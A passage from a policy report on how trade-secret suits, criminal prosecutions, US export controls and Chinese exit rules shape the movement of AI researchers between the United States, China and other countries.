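### When the person or the code is abroad

An American owner can use the Defend Trade Secrets Act against conduct abroad if the person or company responsible is American, or is a permanent resident, or if someone committed "an act in furtherance of the offense" in the United States. If a researcher copies code in San Francisco and flies to Beijing, the law applies because the copying took place in California. It probably does not apply if a Swiss researcher copies the same code in Zurich for a company that does business only in Europe.

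The leading appellate case is *Motorola Solutions v. Hytera* (2024). Hytera, a Shenzhen radio maker, had struggled to build digital two-way radios. It hired three engineers from Motorola's office in Malaysia, who took thousands of technical documents and source code with them. Hytera then sold radios that worked almost exactly like Motorola's. The hiring, the copying and most of the sales took place outside the United States.

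The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, held that the act's rule on foreign conduct covers private lawsuits as well as prosecutions. Hytera had promoted the radios at American trade shows, which the court counted as using the secrets in the United States and therefore as an act in furtherance of the misappropriation. Motorola could therefore recover for Hytera's worldwide sales, and the court upheld $135.8 million in compensation and $271.6 million in punitive damages. Copyright law did not reach as far abroad, and the court reduced a separate $136.3 million copyright award because Motorola had not shown that the relevant copying began in the United States.

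By the same reasoning, the act would probably cover a Chinese AI developer that built a model with stolen training methods and sold American customers access to it, but it might not cover one that served only Chinese customers. The ruling binds only courts in three Midwestern states, though, and judges elsewhere could require a closer link to the United States.

Gathering evidence is slower abroad. An American court can order a company that is party to a lawsuit to hand over documents kept overseas, and can punish it for refusing. But China's Data Security Law forbids organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign courts without official approval, so the company may have to break one country's law or the other's. Witnesses who are not parties to the lawsuit are even harder to reach. The official route is a request through the Chinese Ministry of Justice under a 1970 treaty, which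 can take more than a year, long enough for developers to release several generations of AI models.

A judgment is also worth little if the losing side has nothing the court can reach. Hytera's American subsidiaries filed for bankruptcy a few months after the jury's verdict in 2020. The court had more power over Hytera itself, because it wanted to keep selling abroad. When Hytera pursued a parallel case in Shenzhen against the American judge's orders, the judge banned its radio sales worldwide and fined it $1 million a day. Hytera moved to withdraw the Chinese case, and the appeals court suspended the penalties within weeks.

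No treaty requires China and the United States to enforce each other's civil judgments. Chinese courts have enforced some American commercial judgments since 2017. But when the Supreme People's Court relaxed its approach at the end of 2021, its guidance left out intellectual property and unfair competition, which covers trade secrets in Chinese law. A trade-secret owner who wants to stop a company that operates only in China will usually have to sue there.

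Allied countries don't enforce American judgments automatically either. In 2018 the High Court in London refused to enforce a judgment of about $79 million that the American company SAS Institute had won against a British software firm. English courts had already ruled for the British firm in a related dispute, and a British statute bars courts from enforcing awards that multiply the owner's loss, as this one did. Motorola's punitive damages were exactly twice its compensation, so an English court might have refused to enforce them under that statute.

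American owners of trade secrets can also ask the US International Trade Commission to block imports made with stolen secrets, even if the theft took place entirely abroad. A federal appeals court confirmed this power in 2011 in a case about Chinese railway wheels. In 2015 the same court held that the commission has no power over purely digital transmissions. The commission could therefore block imported devices like the ones Apple and OpenAI are fighting over, but not a model that Americans use over the internet.

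A researcher who takes code and moves abroad may never pay an American judgment but would face its consequences on returning, so a lawsuit could keep that person out of the United States. Nobody seems to have documented this happening to an AI researcher, and it would affect only those accused of taking something. Criminal charges, such as those against the former Google engineer Linwei Ding, give a stronger reason to stay away.

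### Code that becomes public by accident

Code can also leak without being stolen, as when a company mistakenly includes internal files in a public release. Whether it is still a trade secret then depends on how many people saw it and how fast the owner acted. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004), a California appeals court considered a program for unlocking DVDs that a Norwegian teenager had posted online in 1999. The court accepted that brief or obscure publication does not necessarily destroy a trade secret. But this program had spread so widely before the case began that there was no longer a secret to protect, so the court lifted an order against republishing it.

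A person who finds information by accident does not automatically have a right to use it while it is still secret, because the Defend Trade Secrets Act also covers someone who knew that it was a trade secret and that it had reached them by accident or mistake. A laboratory that notices the error within an hour and warns everyone who downloaded the files has a reasonable case. After a week of news coverage and thousands of copies, it probably has no case against people who had no part in the release. Secrets that the published files don't reveal remain protected.

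Code remains under copyright after it is published, so the owner can send takedown notices to sites that host copies. American sites generally comply because doing so protects them from liability. But copyright covers the code as written, not its methods, so a rival may read a leaked file, learn how it handles a problem, and write its own version. Copyright is also uncertain for model weights and for code that an AI system wrote with little human involvement. The owner may still apply for a patent on an invention revealed in the code, but only within a year in the United States, and in Europe accidental publication usually ends the chance immediately.

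Most countries recognise foreign copyrights, so the owner can send notices to hosts abroad or sue them locally. File-sharing networks have no single host to notify. If a host ignores the owner, the owner can also target search engines. In *Google v. Equustek* (2017), a distributor had used a Canadian company's trade secrets to make a competing product, then left the province and kept selling online. Canada's Supreme Court ordered Google to remove the distributor's websites from its search results worldwide, which made them harder to find but did not take them down. Within months, a federal court in California barred the order's enforcement in the United States.

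A foreign company can also learn from a rival's model without leaked code or a new recruit, through distillation, which means training its own model on the rival model's answers. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* treats it as a hard question whether answers available to any paying customer can be trade secrets. When a capability is easier to copy this way, a foreign company gains less by hiring the people who built it.

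### Changes in hiring

The clearest career effect of these suits is that Li lost a job offer. Nobody appears to have compared departures from xAI or Apple before and after they sued, or counted people who turned down an offer because they feared a lawsuit. In the semiconductor industry, a company's reputation for suing seems to affect who leaves, so a similar effect among AI researchers would not be surprising. OpenAI thinks its rivals want their suits to have this effect, and accused xAI of trying to "bully" former employees.

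The rulings give companies reason to change how they recruit. A careful employer will tell candidates in writing to reveal nothing confidential, refuse slides with another company's name on them, and have new staff certify that they kept no files. Investigating further is risky, because an employer that finds stolen files can no longer say it didn't know. Before Uber bought a self-driving start-up in 2016, it commissioned a report on what the founders had kept from their time at Google. Google's sister company Waymo later obtained that report through the courts and used it against Uber, which settled the case for about $245 million in shares. Judge Lin's reasoning may therefore encourage laboratories to instruct recruits firmly but avoid investigating them closely.

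None of this gives a researcher much reason to move to another country. Engineers can move between Californian laboratories at little legal risk if they take nothing with them, but taking code could expose them to a lawsuit in most places with a frontier laboratory. The Chinese rules could make companies there more cautious about hiring several people from one domestic rival, which might lead some of those people to look abroad. But no published count of moves links a move abroad to a lawsuit.

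## American prosecutions and export controls on technical knowledge

A company whose code turns up in China can sue but may never collect damages. The American government has stronger tools. It can arrest the person who copied the code, and it can require a laboratory to get a licence before sharing certain knowledge with a foreign colleague, even one who has taken nothing and has no plans to leave.

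Prosecutions and export controls could each reduce movement between countries without forbidding anyone to travel. Prosecutions may frighten people who have done nothing wrong, and export controls may make foreign researchers less useful to the laboratories that would otherwise hire them.

### The case of Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national who worked as a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). Prosecutors treated 105 of the documents as trade secrets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*. These covered how Google designs its specialised chips and assembles them into supercomputers for training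 AI models.

Meanwhile, while still working at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a start-up in China and then founded another there, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. Prosecutors said he told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In December 2023, less than two weeks before resigning, he downloaded the files to his own computer. The authorities arrested him in March 2024.

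In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets (Justice Department, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*). FDD, a Washington think tank, welcomed the verdict in *Justice Department Marks First Successful Prosecution of Chinese AI-Related Economic Espionage* (2026).

On 20 August, less than seven months after the convictions, Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted Ding on all seven espionage counts but let the theft convictions stand. The prosecution had not proved the link to a foreign government that distinguishes espionage from ordinary theft. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), Chhabria found no sign at trial that any of Ding's colleagues in China had government ties, or that Ding meant to give secrets to an official. Law360's *Ex-Google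 Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes him calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

Prosecutors relied partly on Ding's application to a Shanghai government talent programme, in which he said he planned to help China reach internationally competitive computing power. But he applied at the end of 2023, months after the uploads stopped. The lawyers Adams and Brown (2026), in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, think timing, and even a defendant's ineptitude, can undermine proof of intent. China's offence of supplying secrets overseas doesn't require proof of such intent, so a Chinese prosecutor with the same evidence about an engineer leaving for California would have had a much easier case.

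On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Each theft count carried up to ten years. Receiving less than a full year may matter to a foreign national, because US immigration law treats theft with a sentence of at least a year as an aggravated felony, which makes deportation very hard to fight. The government may still have other grounds for deporting him.

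Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. On 19 October the State Department announced sanctions on Zhisuan and four related bodies: MiraclePlus, a Beijing start-up investor that also runs programmes for entrepreneurs, two of its funds, and a company that one of the funds owns. Americans may no longer buy significant amounts of their shares or debt. The sanctions give Chinese investors a reason to ask whether a founder arriving from an American laboratory has brought trade secrets.

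The case shows the limits of using prosecution to stop engineers from moving abroad. Ding wanted to work in China well before any investigation began, and an engineer who had the same ambition but stole no files could have gone. Prosecutors can also take years to reach a result. In July 2026 the Justice Department dropped a fifteen-year-old case against Pangang, a Chinese state-owned steel group accused of obtaining DuPont's method for making white pigment. *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*, a note by the law firm Sidley, calls the criminal forum "often the hardest and most resource intensive place to obtain a result".

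### What the China Initiative did to scientists

Prosecutions may have a larger effect on people who are never charged. The best evidence comes from the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme against economic espionage that ran from November 2018 to February 2022. Prosecutors soon went well beyond espionage and charged a number of academics with concealing Chinese posts or funding on grant forms. Guo, Aloe and Hao (2021), in *MIT Technology Review*, identified 77 cases. Only 19 included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, and nearly 90 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. Several of the academic cases collapsed, including one against Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

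*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie et al., 2023) tracked the moves of scientists of Chinese descent by the institutions listed on their papers, using a database of more than 200 million publications. It also surveyed 1,304 Chinese-origin scientists with tenured or tenure-track posts at American universities. Of those surveyed, 72 percent said they did not feel safe as academic researchers, 61 percent had thought about leaving the United States, and 45 percent of those who had won federal grants now avoided applying for them.

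The publication records show that 19,955 scientists of Chinese descent who began their careers in the United States left the country between 2010 and 2021, according to a later Stanford summary of the work. Departures were about 75 percent higher after the Initiative began, and about two-thirds of those who left went to China.

These figures don't isolate the effect of the prosecutions. The departure count has no comparison group, and departures were already rising before 2018, while Chinese universities were improving and paying more. The pandemic also fell in the last two years of the data. The survey may not be representative, because an advocacy group for Asian American scholars helped to run it and frightened people may have been more likely to answer. It also asked about thoughts of leaving, which many people may never act on.

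*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon, Murciano-Goroff and Xiao, 2024) compares ethnically Chinese students and scientists with others before and after relations between the United States and China worsened. Between 2016 and 2019, ethnically Chinese graduate students became 16 percent less likely to attend an American doctoral programme, and those who did attend became 4 percent less likely to stay after graduating. In both cases, more of them chose another English-speaking country instead. The productivity of ethnically Chinese scientists in the United States fell by 2 to 6 percent.

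The fall in arrivals was therefore four times as large as the fall in staying. Counting the Chinese researchers already in American laboratories would miss most of the decline for years, until the students who never came would have finished their doctorates. Some of these students went to other English-speaking countries, where they could still work with both the United States and China, which complicates the idea of a pool splitting into American and Chinese halves. The estimates cover the whole deterioration in relations, including visa policy and the trade war, so only part of the effect is due to the Initiative.

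In *The Impact of US–China Tensions on US Science*, Jia, Roberts, Wang and Yang (2024) examined investigations by the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, which began asking universities about undisclosed foreign ties in 2018. They followed more than 113,000 scientists from 2010 to 2021 and compared those who had worked with collaborators in China with those who had worked with collaborators in other foreign countries. The output of scientists with collaborators in China fell relative to that of the other group, and the gap was wider when they weighted papers by impact. They also found signs that some scientists had emigrated.

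*Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Coauthors?* (Aghion et al., 2023) compared Chinese researchers who had American co-authors before 2018 with similar researchers whose foreign co-authors were elsewhere. Afterwards, those with American ties worked less with Americans and moved towards basic research. Their papers and co-authors were also of lower average quality, and this effect was largest for the most productive researchers.

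The comparison groups make these two studies fairly persuasive, because the pandemic and China's rising spending should also have affected researchers with European partners. But neither study measures how many people changed country. Very little of this literature concerns AI or private companies; Jia and colleagues studied medicine and biology, and Xie and colleagues surveyed professors. A frontier AI developer usually publishes less with outsiders and doesn't depend on federal grants, which gave investigators most of their leverage over academics. The outcome in AI so far looks different from what the survey would suggest. Of 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who were at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025.

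### When a conversation counts as an export

A laboratory can break export law without sending anything abroad, because showing controlled technology to a foreign colleague can be a deemed export. The rule is part of the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces. If a laboratory hires an engineer from Shanghai on a work visa, whether it needs a licence depends on what the engineer will see and on the engineer's immigration status.

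The laboratory first has to classify the information. The regulations define "technology" as information necessary for developing, producing or using a particular item, and they cover source code separately. The department keeps a list of controlled items, with the reasons for each control and the countries it applies to. Much ordinary software is not on the list, or falls in a residual category that seldom needs a licence. General methods for training language models have no specific entry, so the engineer can probably read most of the training code. Sharing details of some advanced chipmaking equipment would be more likely to need a licence.

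There must also be a release. Letting the engineer study a controlled design is a release, and so is explaining the design in conversation. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, BIS said in a 2016 rule that theoretical access is not a release and that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily one. Glimpsing the design on a colleague's screen may therefore not count.

American citizens and green-card holders do not count as foreign persons under the export controls. For everyone else, the relevant country is that of their most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so three engineers born in Shanghai can have quite different rights to the same technical knowledge.

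| Engineer's status | The release counts as an export to | Licence needed, if the control covers China but not Canada? |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizen with an American green card | No country | No |
| Chinese citizen who later became a permanent resident of Canada, now on an American work visa | Canada | No |
| Chinese citizen on an American work visa, with no other residency | China | Yes |

The burden therefore falls mainly on recent arrivals. It can last for years, because per-country limits on green cards keep many Chinese and Indian applicants waiting that long.

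If the engineer does need a licence, the laboratory submits an individual application with a résumé. Officials then assess the risk that the technology will end up elsewhere. Until they decide, the laboratory must keep the engineer away from the controlled work. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) notes that some exceptions allow releases to citizens of partner countries without a licence, but no comparable exception covers China. Separate arms regulations are stricter, with a policy of denying licences for Chinese nationals.

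Once anyone can read a paper or download its code, BIS no longer treats the information as subject to its export regulations. A related exemption covers fundamental research, work whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, as long as they have not accepted limits on publication for commercial or security reasons. These exemptions exist partly because restricting information after publication does little for security, and partly because the First Amendment limits the government's power to license speech. A directive that President Reagan signed in 1985 also made it policy to keep fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible.

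Most of what a frontier laboratory holds back would not qualify for the fundamental research exclusion, because the company withholds it for commercial reasons. As laboratories publish less, more of their work can fall under export controls, even if the control list stays the same. A professor who plans to publish and a company engineer can run identical experiments, but only the engineer may need a license to share the technical details with a foreign colleague.

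AI adds a difficulty that other industries don't have, because a model can generate controlled information on request, beyond what is already in a company's files. Just Security gives the example of testing an unreleased model for knowledge of biological or cyber weapons, where the answers themselves could be controlled. A laboratory can't always know beforehand whether they will be, so it may keep certain foreign staff off such tests, which make up a good part of safety research.

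### The control on model weights that never took hold

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration added model weights to the control list as part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which also capped exports of AI chips to many countries. The new control covered the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, except weights that anyone could download. Most companies had until 15 May to comply.

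On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, which it said "stifled American innovation". Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes a promised replacement whose form is uncertain. Chris McGuire, interviewed by ChinaTalk in June 2026, said the government was "not enforcing" the old controls on models. The control formally existed for four months and bound almost nobody, so researchers cannot compare laboratory staff before and after it.

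The measure would have been narrow in any case, because customers who use a model over the internet never receive its weights, though laboratory staff who train, test or repair it sometimes do.

### The order of 12 June 2026

The next control came without notice. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) explains that an executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary arrangement for AI companies to let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement.

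Ten days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, the Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The department gave it 90 minutes, according to HSF Kramer. The order came in an "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately and tells an individual company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The government had used such letters for chips, but nobody had used export controls to cut off access to a frontier model before.

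Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described an order covering foreigners inside and outside the United States, "including foreign national Anthropic employees". The company could not reliably check its customers' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all customers. Just Security reports that foreign staff at the company also lost access.

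On 26 June the department allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (commerce secretary's letter, quoted in Fortune, 2026). Four days later it lifted the controls on both models. The second letter also explicitly ended the requirement for deemed exports, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Users had access again on 1 July.

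Anthropic does not appear to have said how many employees the order affected. *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026) reports government figures showing that the company had 219 people approved for H-1B visas, the usual permit for skilled foreign workers, between the 2021 and 2026 fiscal years. This gives only a rough idea of the scale, because some of those people have probably left or obtained green cards, and other employees work on different visas. No public evidence shows that any affected employees resigned because of the order, but eighteen days is a short time to change employer or country.

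The legal argument for the order is weakest for customers and strongest for employees. The Harvard Law Review essay points out that someone who sends a question to Fable gets an answer but never sees the weights, design or source code, so it is doubtful that Anthropic has released any technology. The government could reply that a rival may train its own model on the answers, but the deemed-export rule already excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled person can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. An engineer who handles the weights, however, has received the technology itself. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) takes the same view of weights, and warns that controlling them could shut out "some of the very researchers needed to fix the problems".

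A court could therefore strike down the ban on foreign customers but leave a ban on foreign staff in place. Legion, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued over the customer ban on 23 June, but a win would not necessarily help an Anthropic researcher on a visa.

The department also treated allies and rivals alike. It cited a regulation about military intelligence in a set of countries that includes China and Russia, but applied the order to every foreign national, so Britons lost access along with Russians. The view that governments divide the pool predicts a break between rival states and little change among allies. For those eighteen days, the order instead separated American citizens and green-card holders from everyone else.

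*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) reports that the government has since finished its "voluntary" framework for new models but hasn't published it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that outsiders don't know which models the framework covers or whether it prevents companies from sharing them with other governments. A foreign researcher considering an offer from an American laboratory can't find out whether a similar letter might arrive next year. Just Security also cites a report in *The Information* that officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees from frontier models, and that industry objections kept the idea out of the executive order.

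Losing access to the best models makes an American job less valuable even if the salary stays the same. In the earlier model of a researcher's choice, this raises G, the gain from moving. For example, a researcher might have a London offer worth $100,000 more than their present job, while changing country would cost them $200,000. With no waiting period and no risk of a lawsuit, the move is worth −$100,000, so the researcher stays. If being shut out of the newest model makes the present job worth $150,000 less, the move is worth $50,000. These numbers are invented, like the earlier ones, but they show how a control can push people to leave even if it doesn't forbid them to stay.

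### Americans who worked for Chinese chipmakers

An order that lasts eighteen days is weak evidence of how controls affect careers. The closest test of a lasting control is one on chips, which affected Americans in China rather than foreigners in America.

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department announced that, from 12 October, "US persons" would need a licence to support the development or production of advanced chips at factories in China. The term covers citizens and green-card holders wherever they live. Unlike the deemed-export rule, which controls information based on who receives it, this rule controlled the person's work, even if it involved no American technology.

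Many of the people affected were born in China or Taiwan, built careers in Silicon Valley, became American citizens and then went back. The *Wall Street Journal* found at least 43 American citizens among the senior executives of 16 listed Chinese chip companies. Someone in that position could apply for a licence they were unlikely to get, leave the job or give up their American status.

Within days of the rule, the Dutch equipment maker ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China, and other suppliers pulled engineers out of Chinese factories. The *Financial Times* reported that Yangtze Memory, a leading Chinese maker of memory chips, had asked Americans in core technical posts to leave. A rule of this kind can make people stop work almost immediately, an effect no study of non-competes has found, and employers could not have prevented it by offering more money.

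But many of those who stopped kept the same employer. An engineer whom ASML recalled from a factory in Wuhan still worked for ASML. In October 2023 the department exempted Americans who work for companies based in the United States or certain allied countries, so such engineers no longer needed a licence under this rule. The rule still applied to Americans employed by Chinese companies.

Others stayed in China. Gerald Yin, who founded the Shanghai equipment maker AMEC after a long career in Silicon Valley, still led the company when its 2024 annual report listed him as a Chinese national. Earlier reports had listed him as American. He seems to have lost his American citizenship as a result of a control meant to deny China his skills. This is only one case, and a founder with a large stake in the company has far more reason to stay than a hired engineer does.

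Nobody seems to have published how many Americans left Chinese chip companies, how many changed nationality, or where those who left went. Without those figures, the rule is good evidence that state controls can interrupt work quickly, but much weaker evidence about where people end up. The rule applies to chip factories, so an American does not fall under it merely by joining a Chinese AI laboratory to train models.

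### Security and recruitment

The argument for limiting access in advance is that a laboratory can't get model weights back once someone has copied them. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and a judgment for damages five years later would not stop them. The Ding case supports the concern about insiders, since Ding went on uploading files for eleven months.

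The Ding case gives less support to sorting people by nationality. Better monitoring of uploads might have caught Ding in the first month, and it would also catch an American with the same plan. Officials can answer that a foreign government has more ways to pressure its own citizens, for instance through relatives at home. This is true, and it doesn't require the person to be disloyal.

The June order had a different justification. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that another company claimed to have "jailbroken" Mythos (bypassed its safeguards) and that Anthropic had declined to pause the release. According to Rozenshtein, the former White House adviser David Sacks said the flaw let users make a working cyber weapon. An official also complained that Anthropic had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls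 on latest AI models*). Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had found only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

By the government's own account, the danger was what outsiders might do with the model. Taking it away from Anthropic's foreign engineers did little to reduce that danger and may have delayed the repair. The restriction on employees looks like a side effect of using export law, which defines its targets by nationality, in a dispute about product safety.

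The government has to weigh any gain in security against the people it may lose. Just Security cites an estimate that in July 2023 roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers based in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated, and it predicts that a regime treating all of them as suspects would push talent abroad. The best evidence for this forecast is modest and comes from universities, where worsening relations cut the arrival of Chinese doctoral students by 16 percent. A laboratory that pays far more than a university could perhaps keep its recruits despite considerable inconvenience, but not easily if they were unable to use its best model.

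Just Security proposes a technology control plan, a middle course that defence and chip companies have used for decades. The laboratory would decide which roles touch sensitive material and investigate people according to how much harm they could do. Most staff would need only a basic check. Those who could copy raw weights or switch off a model's safeguards would face questions about money, travel and foreign contacts. The laboratory would also log prompts to its internal models and their outputs, because a record of opened files would miss anything new that a model generates.

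Such a plan screens people by their conduct instead of excluding whole nationalities, and it would leave most of the pool intact. But it would not affect everyone equally. An engineer with parents in Shanghai would have to explain more foreign contacts than one with parents in Ohio, and after a few rounds of questions might decide that a job in London or Singapore would be less trouble.

California's employment law, which makes it easy to leave a laboratory, also complicates this kind of screening. If an employer uses an outside investigator's report on a candidate, state law requires it to disclose what the inquiry covers, get written consent and let the candidate ask for a copy. Tom Lyons, of a group that works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these rules can stop companies from checking for foreign influence, because a counterintelligence assessment should not be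 shown to the candidate. A presidential memorandum in June included vetting staff in a list of things security agencies might help AI companies with. If the agencies kept the sensitive findings and gave laboratories only a recommendation, a researcher could lose access to a model without learning why.

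## China's limits on leaving, with the security laws of Taiwan and South Korea

American rules on technical knowledge limit what foreign researchers may see at work, but a researcher who cannot accept them can usually quit and go home. Chinese authorities can also stop researchers from leaving the country. They have long controlled foreign travel by senior officials and state executives with access to confidential information, and since 2025 they have reportedly extended such controls to private AI companies.

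A limit on leaving the country affects people who have taken no trade secrets and have no plan to join a rival. It can stop them from attending a conference or visiting family as easily as from taking a job abroad.

### From travel advice to travel approval

In March 2025, two months after the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released its R1 model, news reports said that some of its staff had given up their passports. According to The Decoder, nobody had confirmed whether the order came from DeepSeek's managers or the government, or how many people it covered. DeepSeek then had about 130 employees and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had about 200, so the order covered a few hundred people at most.

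Earlier that month, the *Wall Street Journal* had reported that officials were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. Officials feared that travellers would reveal confidential information about China's progress and that the United States might detain executives to use as bargaining chips, according to *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (Timsina, 2025), which cites the *Journal*'s report. GZERO Media (2025) described warnings from officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang but no official ban. Even so, few people who run a Chinese company would want to ignore the warnings.

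The controls became stricter in 2026, if a Bloomberg report of 26 May is right. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) says that certain people doing advanced AI work at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need official approval before going abroad. The government chooses them by their relevance to national technology priorities, not just their job title, according to Business Today (2026). Those affected include founders and executives as well as researchers.

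All of this comes from anonymous sources. Ghosh (2026) notes in *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* that Reuters could not immediately verify it, and no Chinese agency appears to have published the criteria or a list of companies. The number of people covered is unknown. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* mentions several thousand researchers but gives no source. It also describes employers collecting passports, sometimes as company policy and sometimes as government guidance, which would leave a researcher unsure whom to ask for an exception.

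It is also unclear how often officials refuse approval, and whether a person still needs it after resigning. If the requirement ends with the job, it works rather like a long notice period, but if it continues, it could prevent emigration altogether.

### The exit rules of September 2026

China's State Council, its cabinet, has since given some exit bans a published basis in Order No. 841, which took effect on 15 September 2026. Article 4, as translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), lets the commerce ministry and other central departments stop citizens from leaving if they have broken export-control or technology-trade rules in ways that may endanger industrial or technological security.

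Song and Guan, of the Chinese law firm Han Kun, point out that the article applies only if there has been a violation. Officials may not use it to hold someone solely because of their occupation or employer, and the order creates no general system of exit approval. The travel approvals that Bloomberg reported must therefore have some other basis, perhaps company rules or unpublished instructions.

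The order may help some people, because an older law already allowed exit restrictions and officials must now tell the person in writing the facts and reasons behind the decision and how to challenge it. But they need not do so if this could affect national security or a criminal investigation, and that exception could easily cover a dispute about AI. An exit ban over technology also has no fixed length.

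If citizens committed unlawful acts abroad that endangered national security and interests, another clause lets officials keep them in China for six months to three years after they return. The order doesn't list those acts, so a Chinese citizen who works on military AI for an American company might reasonably hesitate before visiting parents in China.

The internet regulator tried to calm such worries by saying the measures target people involved in illegal cross-border activities, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). A Taiwanese official, Shen Yu-chung, argued that the order "legalizes" border practices that had lacked a legal basis, according to BNN Bloomberg's *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026). Both could be true, since a rule aimed at a few people may still give officials more room to act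 against others.

Many people had heard about the rules before they took effect. One Beijing resident, quoted in *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026), felt no panic "until my social media was full of posts warning about Sept. 15". Chinese researchers may cancel trips that no official would have stopped, just as some workers obey non-competes that are unenforceable.

The order also matters to people changing jobs. Song and Guan advise companies to check whether oral communications, remote access or portable devices could transfer controlled technology abroad, and to conduct a review before an employee joins a foreign competitor. Even an engineer who has copied nothing might therefore worry about explaining a training method to a new team in Singapore.

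That worry is more justified for some technologies than for others. According to a Chinese disputes lawyer's analysis for Chambers, one relevant entry in China's export catalogue, on speech technology and AI interaction interfaces, covers only systems designed specifically for Chinese and minority languages. A general method for training language models doesn't obviously fall under it.

### Sending technical staff abroad

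A company that wants to open a foreign laboratory is subject to a separate regulation, the State Council's Order No. 837 on outbound investment. The order was published on 1 June 2026 and took effect a month later, according to Freshfields' *PRC's First Overarching Outbound Investment Regulation* (2026). Article 13 applies export restrictions to the people a company sends as well as to its files. In the translation quoted by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, it covers "dispatching technical personnel across borders", giving technical guidance from China and arranging training abroad.

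Suppose an AI company in Hangzhou wants to send twenty engineers to a new office in Singapore for a year. Article 13 doesn't stop them if their work involves no controlled technology. If it involves restricted technology, the company needs authorisation, even if the engineers stay in Hangzhou and train their Singapore colleagues by video. The company can't transfer prohibited technology at all. Charltons' *China’s 2026 Outbound Investment Regulations* distinguishes restricted from prohibited technology in this way.

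According to Rajah & Tann Asia, the regulation is meant to stop investors from using overseas deals to avoid existing export approvals, and it creates no new approval system. DLA Piper (2026) makes the same point about staff secondments. Unlike the American deemed-export rule, Article 13 applies when a Chinese investor sends knowledge out of the country.

Article 13 mostly concerns projects. An engineer who resigns and moves to Singapore alone isn't on secondment, so the investment regulation has little to do with the move. But ordinary export rules still apply to any technology the engineer passes on.

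### Non-competes inside China

Chinese AI companies also use non-competes against one another. Zhou Chang, a technical leader of Alibaba's Qwen models, left in 2024 and joined ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. In November of that year, Chinese media reported that Alibaba had begun arbitration, accusing Zhou of breaching a non-compete. The dispute did not concern leaving the country.

Recent official policy has tried to limit non-compete clauses. Unlike the labour ministry's guidelines, a Supreme People's Court interpretation in force since 1 September 2025 binds lower courts. Under it, a non-compete has no effect on a worker who never had access to the employer's secrets. If a clause's scope, territory or length is out of proportion to the secrets the worker knew, the excess is invalid. This should help junior staff and salespeople more than senior AI researchers, who usually know many secrets.

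The Chinese government therefore seems to be reducing employers' power to restrict ordinary workers while tightening its own restrictions on a few specialists. If both policies work, people will move more freely between Chinese companies but less freely out of China.

In the earlier model of a researcher's choice, a two-year non-compete clause would give a Chinese researcher a reason to consider moving to California, although the old employer could still pursue the researcher's assets in China. A travel-approval requirement can block that move. A researcher subject to both restrictions would have to wait, change field or stay in the old job.

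### How Manus moved to Singapore and Meta had to give it up

The best-known attempt to move an AI project out of China involved Manus, a software agent that plans and carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports. Manus is not strictly a frontier AI developer, because at launch it relied largely on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude. But its history is the clearest public example of how China treats a company that leaves.

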